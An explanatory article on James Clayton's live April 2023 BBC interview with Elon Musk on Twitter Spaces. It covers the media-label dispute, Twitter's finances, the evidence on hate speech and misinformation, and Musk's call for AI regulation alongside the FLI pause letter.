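# James Clayton's live BBC interview with Elon Musk on Twitter Spaces, April 2023

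## How did the interview come about, and what did it cover?

On the evening of Tuesday 11 April 2023 (already 12 April in Britain), the BBC journalist James Clayton interviewed Elon Musk live at the San Francisco headquarters of Twitter, the social network Musk had bought the previous October. The interview went out on the BBC's news channel and on Twitter Spaces, Twitter's live audio rooms, where any user can listen and the host can let listeners speak. They talked mostly about how Musk was running Twitter. Musk also called for a body to regulate AI, two weeks after signing an open letter that asked for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

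Clayton was the BBC's North America technology reporter. Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and had co-founded OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and later left its board. He had paid $44bn for Twitter and taken it private, so the company no longer had to publish audited accounts. In the six months since, he had dismissed much of the staff and begun selling the blue tick that once marked accounts whose identity Twitter had checked. He had also closed the communications department, and journalists who wrote to it received an automatic emoji reply, as Cheddar's *Musk says owning Twitter painful but needed to be done* noted. A long interview with a mainstream broadcaster was therefore unusual. Musk renamed the network X in July 2023. It later merged with his AI company, xAI, which SpaceX then bought, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

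### The dispute over the BBC's label

The interview grew out of a dispute over how Twitter labelled news organisations. *Twitter labels NPR's account as 'state-affiliated media,' which is untrue* (Michigan Public, 2023) reported that on Tuesday 4 April Twitter gave the main account of NPR, the American public radio network, the label it applied to official mouthpieces in Russia and China. NPR stopped tweeting that day. *Elon Musk changes NPR’s Twitter label to ‘Government-funded Media’* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Twitter changed the label to "Government-funded Media" that Saturday and also applied it to the BBC and Voice of America. Twitter deleted a passage from its guidelines that had given the BBC and NPR as examples of outlets that were editorially independent and therefore not state-affiliated.

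The BBC objected that the British public pays for it through the licence fee, a charge on households. The fee raised £3.8bn in 2022, about 71% of the BBC's £5.3bn income. The government also gives more than £90m a year to the BBC World Service, a little under 2% of the total. "Government funded" therefore described only a small part of the budget.

Over the weekend Clayton emailed Musk a link explaining this. Clayton recalls in *Elon Musk* that Musk answered personally, asking whether the label was accurate. Clayton's editor suggested trying for an interview. On Tuesday lunchtime Clayton wrote again, asking to talk about Musk's first six months at Twitter, and Musk replied, "Sure, how about tonight?"

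During the interview, Musk promised to change the BBC's label to "publicly funded", reasoning that the BBC could hardly object to its description of itself. Twitter made the change several hours later, but the BBC found that the new label still linked to a page about government and state-affiliated media.

Musk told Clayton that the new wording would apply to NPR too, but Twitter had not made the change by Wednesday morning, when NPR announced that it would stop posting on its 52 accounts. It was the first major news organisation to do so, according to *NPR quits Twitter after being falsely labeled as ‘state-affiliated media’* (Folkenflik, 2023). Less than 1% of NPR's $300m annual budget came directly from the federally funded Corporation for Public Broadcasting. The indirect share was somewhat higher, because NPR also received programming fees from its member stations, which drew about 13%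 of their own money from public sources. John Lansing, NPR's chief executive, said that the issue was editorial independence and that NPR would not return immediately even if Twitter removed the label. Twitter soon appeared to have dropped its media labels altogether, according to The Conversation's *Twitter drops government funded label for media organisations*.

### A live broadcast on Musk's own platform

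Clayton had a few hours to prepare for the kind of interview that broadcasters usually arrange well in advance. Shortly before the start, Musk's team insisted that it go out live on Twitter Spaces, as Clayton recounted the next day on BBC Radio 4's *The Media Show* (2023). According to *Rolled*, by the newsletter writer brokenbottleboy, the demand came at 7.55 pm, five minutes before the agreed time, and was "non-negotiable". The BBC accepted and told Musk that it would also carry the interview live. "Cool," he said. A critical commentary by Disconnect repeated a claim that Clayton had only 20 minutes' notice of the interview itself, which does not fit his account of the lunchtime emails.

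The format favoured Musk. Because the interview was live, the BBC could not check his figures before broadcasting them, and Clayton had only his notes to test them against. The listeners on Spaces were users of Musk's own network, many of them presumably his followers. Musk also turned questions back on Clayton, most awkwardly when he pressed him for an example of the hateful posts Clayton had mentioned.

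After Clayton's last question, Musk stayed to take questions from listeners. Mike Wendling reported on the BBC live page (Durbin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) that Musk opened this session to just a few people, including influencers from the right-wing fringe. Prompted by one of them, Musk defended a far-right internet troll recently convicted of tricking people into wasting their votes in the 2016 presidential election. In response to another question, he said that Twitter and Tesla were buying chips for AI.

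Reported lengths differ mainly because some cover only the interview and others the whole event. The interview was planned for 30 minutes. Clayton questioned Musk for "nearly an hour", according to the BBC's *Six things we learned from Elon Musk interview*, and the BBC (2023) lists the podcast of the full conversation at 60 minutes. Clayton put the whole event at about 90 minutes, which leaves roughly half an hour after the formal interview. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk* gives 10.10 pm as the end time. If both figures are right, the broadcast began at about 8.40 pm rather than at 8 pm.

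The audience figure comes from Twitter's own count. According to Clayton, Musk's team said more than 3 million people logged in to listen on Spaces, while Fortune (2023) gave a reported 3.3 million listeners "at one point". It is unclear from these reports whether Twitter counted everyone who joined or the number listening at one moment. Neither figure includes people who watched or listened through the BBC.

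### The topics, and Musk's account of the business

Clayton began with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Going by the order in Digital Trends' report, they then discussed Musk's view of his first months, the layoffs, hate speech, advertisers and finances, the *New York Times*' refusal to pay for its blue tick, and a possible US ban on TikTok. Near the end, Musk spoke about how the press had treated him. It is unclear from the reports when they discussed AI, Covid misinformation, Donald Trump's return to Twitter, Musk's vote for Joe Biden, his nights on a couch in the office library, and his advice to himself not to tweet after 3 am. Musk also said he had appointed his dog as chief executive when asked about his promise to find a new one.

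After the formal interview, Clayton raised an old story about a Zambian gem mine, and Musk denied that his father had ever owned a share in one. Disconnect pointed out that Musk had said in 2014 that his father did own a share.

Clayton asked whether Musk had bought Twitter because a court was going to force him to. "Yeah, yeah I did," Musk replied. He had built up a stake in early 2022, offered to buy the company and then tried to withdraw, and Twitter had sued to make him complete the deal. He did so before the trial, so no judge ruled on the matter, and his answer concerned what he had expected a Delaware court to do. Bruce Daisley, who had run Twitter's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said Musk had never admitted this before. Musk still maintained that buying the company had been right and said he would refuse $44bn for it now, though he might sell to someone who cared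 enough about the truth.

Twitter's staff had fallen by roughly 80%, from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. The 6,500 who left included people who had resigned, as Hetzner (2023) made clear in *Elon Musk defends jobs bloodbath at Twitter*, although some BBC coverage described them all as sacked. Musk called the process painful and conceded that he had not dismissed everyone in person. He rejected Clayton's suggestion that it had been uncaring: "If the whole ship sinks, then nobody's got a job." Jo Keddie, a lawyer for many of the British employees, told the BBC that financial trouble did not release Twitter from its legal duty to consult them, and that some had been locked out of the office and the computer systems without warning.

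Musk said Twitter was now "roughly breaking even" and could be "cash flow positive" that quarter, meaning more money would come in than go out. He added that almost all advertisers had come back or had said they would.

### Did Twitter have four months to live?

Musk justified the layoffs with a sum, which Hetzner quoted in full. Before the takeover Twitter had annual revenue of about $4.5bn and costs of about the same. Revenue then dropped to $3bn and costs rose to $6bn, and the company had $1bn in the bank. The arithmetic is sound:

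- $6bn of costs less $3bn of revenue leaves a shortfall of $3bn a year, or $250m a month.
- $1bn in cash, divided by $250m a month, lasts four months.

Some reports garbled the figures. Mobile World Live gave revenue of $4.5bn, costs of $4.5bn and a negative cash flow of $3bn, which cannot all be true. The BBC's live page mentioned the fall in revenue but left out the rise in costs. Without that rise, the money would have lasted eight months.

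Musk's starting revenue figure looks low. Twitter's published revenue for 2021 was $5.08bn, according to Local 10's *Twitter posts loss for 2021 but stock up on share buyback* (2022). Advertising alone brought in $4.7bn over its last four quarters as a public company, according to Silicon UK's *X Ad Sales Projected To Fall More Than 50 Percent*. Sales may have weakened by the autumn of 2022, which would narrow the gap.

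The $3bn figure has better support. In December 2022 Musk forecast sales of that size for 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, and documents the company later submitted to American state regulators support his forecast. According to Weiss, in *We now know just how much money Elon Musk's X made*, they show revenue of $1.48bn for the first half of 2023, roughly 40% less than a year earlier. That is about $3bn at an annual rate.

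Costs before the takeover are harder to judge. The BBC compared 2021 sales of $5bn with costs of $5.5bn and concluded that Twitter had been spending more than it earned. But that year's operating loss of $493m reflected a one-time litigation charge, as Hypebeast's *Twitter Announces Q4 Earnings, Over $5 Billion USD in Annual Revenue* noted. The settlement of a shareholder lawsuit largely explained the net loss of $221m. Without that charge, Musk's description of Twitter as roughly breaking even is fair. Twitter had made a profit in only two years, 2018 and 2019, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk* (2023).

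The rise from $4.5bn to $6bn matches the $1.5bn a year that Twitter now owed on the debt from Musk's purchase. Musk had given the same figure at a conference in March, according to *Despite outages and bankruptcy threats, Twitter could break even on cash flow* (Ludlow, 2023), so his account is consistent, but both statements are his own.

The figure of $1bn in the bank has the least evidence to support it. The newsletter 10K Club, which got some other figures wrong in its summary of Twitter's annual report, listed $6.4bn in cash at the end of 2021. Twitter published no audited accounts after the takeover that would let an outsider trace the difference.

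The figures make a cash crisis plausible, but they describe Twitter after Musk bought it. Half of the $3bn shortfall was the cost of his debt and the other half was lost revenue. Musk attributed the lost revenue to the business cycle and advertisers' political concerns, while critics blamed it partly on his own decisions. By his own numbers, Twitter was covering its costs when he took over. The four-month estimate also assumes that Musk would put in no more money. Clayton touched on this when he asked how much Musk was worth (almost $190bn, by *Forbes*' estimate), and Musk answered that selling Tesla shares was difficult for him.

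The claim to be breaking even has held up less well than the sum. To break even on $3bn of revenue while paying $1.5bn on its debt, Twitter would have had to cut its other costs by two thirds. Only five weeks before the interview, Musk had said it was burning cash at about $1.5bn a year. Molla reports, in *Musk’s X lost nearly half a billion dollars in the first quarter*, that the state filings record a loss of $456m for the first quarter of 2023, which had ended eleven days before he spoke. The filings do not refute him outright, because a loss can include charges that the company does not pay in that quarter. But his forecast failed, since in July he said that cash flow was still negative because of the debt and a fall of about 50% in advertising revenue, as Diaz (2023) reports in *Elon Musk admits Twitter has ‘negative cash flow’*.

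His remark about advertisers could be literally true and still mislead, since a company that returns may spend far less than before. Twitter's ten largest advertisers spent $71m in September and October 2022 and $7.6m in February and March 2023, according to Disconnect's commentary. Twitter's total advertising revenue fell from more than $1bn a quarter in 2022 to a little over $600m a quarter in 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s X is seeing ad revenue plunge by half* (Wagner, 2023).

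The BBC acknowledged on the day that it could not check Musk's financial claims because Twitter was now private. Some of Twitter's finances became public again in May 2026, when SpaceX filed to sell shares. Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* highlighted a further $595m fall in advertising revenue in 2024. The company-wide revenue figures that *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) took from the filing begin in 2023, so they cannot settle how much cash Twitter held when Musk arrived.

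## Was Musk right about hate speech and misinformation on Twitter?

The interview drew most attention for an argument about hate speech. Musk came out of it better on air because Clayton could not back up a claim he had made. But studies from the time and since found that hateful posts had become more common under Musk's ownership, and the independent evidence on misinformation goes against him too.

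### How the argument went

Public's *Why The People Who Cry "Hate Speech!" Are The Biggest Haters*, a newsletter article that sides with Musk, includes a transcript. Clayton began by saying that people recently involved in moderation thought Twitter had too few staff left to police the site, particularly for hate speech. Musk asked what hate speech he meant and whether Clayton had seen a rise himself. Clayton said he got more of it in "For You", the feed of posts Twitter recommends to each user, but would not speak for the rest of Twitter.

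Musk asked Clayton what he meant by hateful. Clayton suggested content that provokes a reaction, perhaps something "slightly racist or slightly sexist". This was a weak definition, and Musk immediately asked whether Twitter should ban anything slightly sexist. Clayton said he was not saying that. Musk then asked for a single example of hateful content. Clayton could not give one, and said he had not used the For You feed for three or four weeks. Musk told him that he didn't know what he was talking about and accused him of lying.

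Clayton mentioned outside research only after this, according to Public's transcript. He said that many organisations had reported a rise, and named the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British think tank. Musk replied that people say "all sorts of nonsense". He asked again for an example, and Clayton moved on.

Whether Clayton could support his anecdote is a separate question from whether hate speech had risen across Twitter. Musk had a fair point about the anecdote, since Clayton's vague memory of a feed he no longer read is poor evidence. But this does not show that Clayton lied, which would require him to have believed his claim was false. People often remember an impression without remembering the posts behind it.

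Finding out whether hateful posts became more common on Twitter after the takeover requires counting them in the same way before and after it. An example would only have shown that such posts existed. Experts asked by AFP named dozens, including posts by neo-Nazis and white supremacists. Musk had no count either. "My experience is there is less misinformation rather than more," he told Clayton, according to the BBC.

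### Musk's own case

More broadly, Musk questioned who should decide what counts as misinformation. Disconnect quoted him as saying, "One person's misinformation is another person's information." The BBC reported that he doubted journalists were fair judges of truth and that he trusted "ordinary people" more.

Musk wanted governments to define hate speech explicitly in law, and Twitter to take down what each country's law required. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reported his example of a user advocating murder, which is illegal. This rule is simple, but in the United States it would leave most hateful posts up, because the First Amendment protects them. It was also looser than Twitter's own rules, which still prohibited slurs and dehumanising attacks. Disconnect argued that Twitter did not apply the principle consistently. Twitter faced possible fines in Germany for leaving illegal posts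 up and had refused a Brazilian request to remove posts promoting school shootings, yet it took down a great deal of content for the Indian government.

Musk gave two reasons for thinking misinformation had fallen. One was that Twitter had "eliminated so many of the bots" that pushed scams and spam, as Durbin and colleagues reported. Clayton thought this was Musk's weakest answer, and it is incomplete, because much false content comes from real people with large followings, and deleting spam bots doesn't stop them.

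The other reason was Community Notes, Twitter's system in which users write and rate corrections that appear under posts. It fits Musk's preference for ordinary people over journalists. But notes can only correct factual claims, so they do little against slurs or threats.

When Clayton raised Twitter's decision in November 2022 to stop enforcing its COVID misinformation policy, Musk asked whether the BBC had changed its own. The Blaze's *Elon Musk leaves BBC reporter stunned after he turns the tables* quotes much of what followed. Musk said COVID was "no longer an issue". He asked whether the BBC held itself responsible for misinformation about masks and for not reporting vaccine side effects, and said the British government had pressured it to change its editorial policy. Clayton objected that the interview was not about the BBC. "Oh, you thought it wasn't?" Musk said. Clayton replied that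 he did not represent the BBC's editorial policy, and changed the subject again.

Musk could fairly ask about the BBC's pandemic coverage, but even serious failings there would not justify Twitter's decision, which he barely defended. In the exchange as The Blaze quotes it, he named no BBC report, although he had just called Clayton a liar for failing to name a specific tweet.

### What researchers had found by April 2023

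The best-known figures came from groups that monitor social media, including the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). Frenkel and Conger (2022) reported them in the *New York Times* article *Hate Speech’s Rise on Twitter Is Unprecedented, Researchers Find*. Slurs against Black Americans roughly tripled, from an average of 1,282 a day before Musk bought Twitter to 3,876 a day afterwards. Slurs against gay men rose by 58%, from 2,506 to 3,964 a day.

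These are counts of words, so they can include people quoting a slur or using it among themselves. They also describe the weeks just after the takeover. Klepper (2022) reported that the CCDH had found one anti-Black slur more than 26,000 times in the first week, about 3,700 a day, which is close to the later figure. Miller (2023) recalled that Twitter's safety chief at the time blamed a "focused, short-term trolling campaign". If that were right, the numbers might have fallen long before Clayton interviewed Musk.

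The research Clayton named is better evidence on this point because it covers a longer period. In *Antisemitism on Twitter Before and After Elon Musk’s Acquisition*, Miller, Weir and colleagues (2023) used more than twenty machine-learning models to identify 325,739 plausibly antisemitic English-language tweets from June 2022 to February 2023. The weekly average rose 106%, from 6,204 before the takeover to 12,762 after it, and stayed high for months.

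Twitter may have been removing more antisemitic tweets than before. According to ISD's *Understanding antisemitism on Twitter after Musk* (2023), 12% of those posted after the takeover had since become unavailable, compared with 6% of the earlier ones. That still left about 11,200 a week available, up from 5,800 before the takeover. Some of the increase probably had causes outside Twitter. The rapper Kanye West made antisemitic remarks in autumn 2022, and the tweets in the sample included support for him.

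On misinformation, the BBC cited a study by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. The study, *Twitter Misinformation Superspreaders See Huge Spike in Engagement Post-Acquisition by Elon Musk* (Brewster, Wang and Pavilonis, 2022), examined 25 widely followed accounts linked to sites that repeatedly publish false information. It compared the week after the takeover with an earlier week in October. Likes and retweets rose from 1,983,953 to 3,115,664, an increase of 57%, which the BBC rounded to "almost 60%". The accounts had tweeted only 6% more. Engagement with 25 accounts linked to highly rated sites rose by less than 4%, so the increase was not general.

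This covered only one week, shortly before the American midterm elections, and NewsGuard rated publishers rather than individual tweets, so likes for accurate posts from unreliable sites also counted. Poynter (2023) described a broader study by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, which followed 490 accounts that regularly posted popular links to known misinformation. These accounts received 44% more interactions on average after the takeover. Musk contributed to this himself by repeatedly interacting with four of the five accounts that gained the most influence.

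An earlier BBC investigation, *The haters and conspiracy theorists back on Twitter*, looked at more than 1,100 banned accounts that Twitter had let back between 27 October 2022 and 10 January 2023, all with over 10,000 followers. Journalists searched them for keywords and read dozens or sometimes hundreds of posts from each. Nearly 190 accounts promoted hate or violence and more than 270 spread misinformation, mostly about elections and COVID vaccines. Most of the accounts did neither. Twitter's rules said that it might label or remove false claims about elections, but none of those the journalists saw had a label. The sample covers only reinstated accounts, so it cannot show whether Twitter as a whole got worse.

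Clayton could therefore have cited several studies, including some from the BBC. Five weeks earlier, the BBC had used ISD data to report a 69% rise in new accounts that followed misogynistic and abusive profiles. Musk had publicly mocked that report (Hetzner, 2023), so a challenge on the subject was predictable.

### Counting posts and counting views

Twitter replied that these researchers were measuring the wrong thing. They counted hateful posts, or the likes and retweets that unreliable accounts received, while Twitter counted impressions, the number of times users saw a hateful post.

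Both measures are useful. The number of posts measures how much abuse people write, and one abusive reply can hurt its target even if nobody else reads it. The number of views measures how much hate reaches users overall. If Twitter leaves hateful posts up but stops recommending them, the number of hateful posts can rise while their views fall. Musk described his policy as "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach".

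Only Twitter had the view counts from before the takeover. In November 2022 Musk tweeted a graph that he said showed hate speech impressions had fallen by a third. Frenkel and Conger noted that he did not give the underlying numbers or his method.

Twitter offered more detail in March 2023, three weeks before the interview, when it published an analysis by the software company Sprinklr. The Hindu reported that Sprinklr had searched English-language tweets from January and February for 300 slurs and found about 550,000 containing at least one. According to Social Media Today, Sprinklr's AI model classified only about 15% of these as toxic, because people mostly used the words in casual greetings or had reclaimed them. The toxic tweets received 67% fewer impressions per tweet than the non-toxic ones.

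This is a reasonable criticism of studies that only count slurs, but it applies much less to the ISD's, which classified whole tweets. The criticism also does not show that hate speech had declined, because Sprinklr compared two kinds of tweet from the same two months, both after the takeover. Twitter users raised other objections in a proposed Community Note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), that much hate speech contains no slurs and that Twitter had not published its list.

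In July 2023 Sprinklr estimated that hate speech impressions were 30% lower than before the purchase, according to PinkNews' *Twitter claims hate speech is 30 per cent lower since Elon Musk* (2023). By then outsiders had trouble checking such claims. PolitiFact reported that Twitter had begun charging $42,000 to $210,000 a month for the data access many researchers relied on. The company later sued the CCDH over how it collected data for research critical of the platform. A federal judge in California dismissed the company's claims, the Knight First Amendment Institute reported.

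### What later research found

Two peer-reviewed studies have since measured hate speech and bots together. In *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) studied tweets from 2022. They listed 49 hateful words, mostly from hate forums on Reddit, and collected tweets containing them from random five-minute periods each day. They then used Google's Perspective software to remove tweets that were not toxic or were mainly sexual. Hateful tweets rose sharply after the takeover, while tweets containing the ordinary word "thing" stayed level. Among users who posted hateful tweets that autumn, the share of hate speech in their tweets quadrupled at first and then settled above its old level.

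Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk’s leadership*, extended the work to 9 June 2023, so their data include the week of the interview. They checked 100 posts that had passed the filter and judged 91 of them clearly harmful. Their main results were:

- Hateful posts rose from an estimated 2,179 a week before the purchase to 3,246 after it, or by about 50%. Ordinary posts rose by 8%.
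- Posts with transphobic slurs more than tripled, those with racist slurs rose by 42%, and those with homophobic slurs by about a third.
- Likes on hateful posts rose by 70% in total. (The abstract calls this a doubling, which the paper's figures do not support.)

The largest spike came in April 2023, the month of the interview, during a backlash against a Bud Light advertisement featuring a transgender woman. Without the peak week, the overall increase is still 44%.

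The likes also provide a rough test of Twitter's claim about views. If hateful posts rose by 50% while total views of them fell by 30%, the average hateful post must have received less than half as many views as before. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, but in 2023 posts with more likes tended to have more views (a correlation of 0.61). Likes per hateful post rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7, rather than halving. This makes Twitter's figure hard to believe without the data behind it, but does not disprove it, because likes are an imperfect substitute for views and Sprinklr may have defined hate speech differently.

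Hickey and colleagues say they cannot attribute the increase in hate speech to any particular policy. It began just before Musk took over, perhaps because users expected looser rules. Clayton, though, had said only that there was more hateful content, not that Musk had caused it. The study also covered only posts in English, which make up about 31% of the total, and measured only open abuse, not coded language.

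The evidence doesn't support Musk's claim about bots either. In the 2023 study, accounts looked more like spammers and fake followers after the takeover, although "astroturf" accounts, which fake popular support for a cause, seemed to decline. The 2025 study looked for groups of accounts that posted the same hashtags, shared the same posts or were active at the same times, and found no significant change in how much they posted. Randomly chosen accounts looked somewhat more like bots than before, but this could be because human users had left. Twitter did delete accounts, and said in March 2023 that it had removed 400,000 in one month, but new ones may have replaced them.

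On misinformation, *Declining information quality under new platform governance* provides a broader check than NewsGuard's single week of data. Its data include a 10% random sample of posts worldwide, and it uses NewsGuard's ratings to score the sites users linked to. The share of links to low-quality sources was larger after the purchase, but still small.

### How people judged the interview

Musk's supporters thought he had exposed a journalist for repeating a claim the journalist could not defend. Musk shared memes mocking the interview that night and promoted the hate speech clip to his followers. The newsletter Public called Clayton "plainly unprepared" and criticised him for accepting the ISD's findings without question. Public had its own quarrel with the ISD, which it accused of lying about the newsletter's author and wanting platforms to censor him.

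Critics of Musk were also hard on Clayton. Disconnect found him badly prepared and argued that his mistake was to accept Musk's invitation to compare personal experiences when the research contradicted Musk. As a result, he had no figures ready when Musk said that misinformation was falling. Stokel-Walker (2023), in *If Elon Musk thinks running Twitter has been painful*, focused more on Musk's performance, which he described as "fooling no one".

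The criticism of Clayton's preparation is fair, even though he had only a few hours' notice and was broadcasting live. He mentioned the ISD's research too late and left out its main finding, that antisemitic tweets had doubled. If he had opened with that finding, Musk would have had to dispute a published count instead of one reporter's memory.

A Daily Maverick column called Musk's tactics disingenuous, but most of the readers who commented on it took his side. One wrote that if Clayton had really seen many instances of hate speech, he should easily have been able to name one.

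## What did Musk say about AI, and what did the letter he had signed ask for?

AI took up far less of the broadcast than the argument over hate speech. Musk called for a regulator in a sentence or two, and most of his other remarks on AI were answers to listeners. The pause letter he had signed about two weeks earlier was much more detailed and asked for considerably more.

### Musk's remarks in the broadcast

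Mobile World Live reported that Musk wanted a regulatory body to make sure AI "doesn't present a danger to the public". He also said that AI had been in development for a long time and had taken off because ChatGPT provided "an easy interface". The Standard quoted the remark about a regulator in slightly different words, which suggests that each outlet took it down separately. Both reports contain errors on other subjects, but Musk very probably said something close to what they quoted.

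Neither outlet reported what powers Musk wanted the body to have, or whether it should be able to stop a company from training a model. Both mentioned the pause letter only as background. The BBC released the conversation as a podcast, but there seems to be no full published transcript. The reports that quote Musk on AI do not mention him discussing his signature or repeating the call for a pause, though he may have done so in a part that went unreported.

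The BBC's own summaries left AI out. Durbin and colleagues listed subjects other than Twitter that Musk discussed, including his vote for Joe Biden and his plan to turn an office building into a homeless shelter, but not his call for a regulator. The podcast's description doesn't mention it either. The omission was reasonable, since the interview was about Twitter.

The fullest written account of the listener questions is Video Highlight's *Elon Musk Destroys BBC Live On Twitter (BRUTAL!)*, an apparently machine-written summary of a recording. It is a poor source for who said what, because for long stretches it calls Musk "Jack Dorsey", the name of Twitter's co-founder, and at one point it names the podcaster Joe Rogan as the person asking the questions. It is more useful for the order of events and for remarks that another source confirms.

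Musk also answered a question about GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that companies use to train large AI models. According to the summary, the question came from the account Whole Mars Blog after Clayton had left. The listener asked about reports that Twitter had bought 10,000 GPUs for a generative AI project, which would produce text or images. Today in the Markets traces that figure to Business Insider. Tom's Hardware's *'Everyone and Their Dog is Buying GPUs,' Musk Says* quotes his reply: "It seems like everyone and their dog is buying GPUs at this point." Musk added that "Twitter and Tesla are certainly buying GPUs."

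Musk confirmed that Twitter and Tesla were buying chips, but not how many or what for. Twitter already used AI to choose which posts to show people, and Tesla used it for driving software, so the purchases didn't necessarily mean that either company was building a rival to ChatGPT. Tom's Hardware found one retailer selling Nvidia's newest AI chip, the H100, for $30,603. At that price, the reported 10,000 chips would have cost about $306m, although Twitter may have bought a cheaper model or received a bulk discount. Musk also seems to have told the listener that people underestimated Dojo, Tesla's own supercomputer.

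The same listener session covered marking AI-generated content. Video Highlight credits the suggestion that Twitter should flag such posts first to Whole Mars Blog and then to Musk, so it is unclear whose idea it was. Musk appears to have supported it, saying that people should indicate when content is not real and that Twitter's goal was to work out what was real.

He seems to have been more interested in paid verification as a defence against chatbots. If every account had to pay the $100 a year he mentioned for a subscription, running a million fake ones would cost $100m a year. He predicted that social networks without paid verification would become irrelevant. The fee might well deter someone from running bots in bulk, but it does not identify AI-generated material, which a paying human can still post.

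### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, and most news coverage followed about a week later. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

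The letter asked for a pause only on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Companies could keep selling existing products, and researchers could continue most of their work. FLI explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request concerned a very small number of organisations able to train models of this size. A company behind OpenAI could keep training until it reached GPT-4's level.

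During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is a very demanding standard, and FLI's support for it was thin. FLI claimed in a footnote that there was ample legal precedent, but its example was a set of AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles require only that systems avoid "unreasonable safety risk", which a system could do while still leaving plenty of reasonable doubt about its safety.

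FLI argued for stopping because AI systems were becoming as good as people at general tasks, and labs were racing to build stronger ones that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. FLI thought the labs might like to slow down but feared losing ground to competitors, so a commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure on each. It also cited OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their computing power grew. FLI replied, "That point is now."

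In the letter's best-known passage, the signatories ask whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. They held that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, which would rule out Musk himself, since he ran several technology companies.

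Alongside the pause, FLI wanted AI developers to help policymakers set up:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and records of origin, to help people tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm caused by AI
- public funding for technical safety research
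- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

The regulator Musk spoke of matches the first item. FLI set out its version in a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), on 12 April, the day of the interview in British time. The paper recommended national AI agencies based on a model by the economist Anton Korinek. Each agency would decide which advanced systems to supervise, require developers to assess the effects of those systems, and have the authority to act on the risks it found. Musk's remark is compatible with such an agency, but also with a much weaker one. It does not imply support for a pause, since a government can regulate AI without halting any training.

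The flag for AI-generated posts resembles the third item, but a watermark is a signal that the developer builds into the material so that software can detect it later on any website. A flag on Twitter would depend on Twitter finding out that a post was synthetic, or on the user admitting it, which someone trying to deceive people would have no reason to do.

Musk's answer about GPUs relates to the second item. FLI pointed out in its policy paper that training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months. It wanted governments to grant access to large amounts of computing power only after a full risk assessment, and to require sellers to check who their customers were. Under these rules, a company buying 10,000 GPUs for AI might have had to complete an assessment first. Musk does not appear to have told the listener whether he favoured such rules.

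The letter does not make Musk's point about ChatGPT's interface. He was explaining why the public had noticed AI, whereas FLI was worried about what the systems could now do. Both can be right, but an easier interface would not in itself be a reason to stop training larger models.

### Who was behind it, and Musk's link to FLI

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits. According to FLI, the other signatories, who would include Musk, took no part in writing it and learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign.

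Musk did have a financial link to FLI. In January 2015 he gave $10m for research into safe and beneficial AI, and FLI administered the money. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that Musk advised, announced the donation at the time. Most of the money was for technical research, and the rest was for work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. FLI describes the donation in *Finances* as seed funding for the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety.

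FLI says Musk is far from its main backer. It says it has since received more than 1,800 donations, the largest by far from Vitalik Buterin, a computer programmer, in 2021, and that it accepts no money from AI companies, including Musk's. It also says donors do not influence its positions, except for Jaan Tallinn, a past donor who votes as one of its five directors. The grant is a good reason to mention the connection when reporting Musk's signature, but weak evidence that he shaped a letter written eight years later.

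The letter also had support well beyond Musk's circle. By 31 March more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, and the total eventually reached 31,810. Signatories included Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The early list was unreliable because the letter leaked before FLI was ready and people added false names. FLI said it then improved its checks and that the names at the top were genuine. It also acknowledged that some signatories did not agree with every part of the text.

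### The objections

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that a pause could not work effectively without governments. The signatories had partly anticipated this by asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs failed to agree, but they did not explain which governments should act or under what law. FLI's April paper proposed that built-in software on advanced AI chips should alert regulators to large unauthorised training runs. It argued that computing power is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms, because it can be measured and only a few companies supply the chips. Such a system might eventually have made a pause enforceable, but governments did not have one in 2023 and were unlikely to build it within six months.

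Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, told Reuters that he did not understand who was supposed to stop or whether every country would agree to stop, and he doubted that asking one group to pause would solve anything. FLI replied that only a few developers could train such models, that nobody would "win" by building an uncontrollable system, and that six months was too short for others to catch up.

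The last part of this reply has a serious weakness, because six months was only the minimum. In the same paper, FLI asked for a pause until the labs had protocols that ensured their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and nobody knew how long that would take. A short pause would have given competitors little time to catch up, but would probably have ended before anyone could meet the standard. A pause long enough to meet it would have made Gates's question about other countries much harder to answer.

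Two days after the interview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". In its answers to critics, FLI suggested that the limit could be a set amount of computation, which most researchers considered a good proxy for a model's power.

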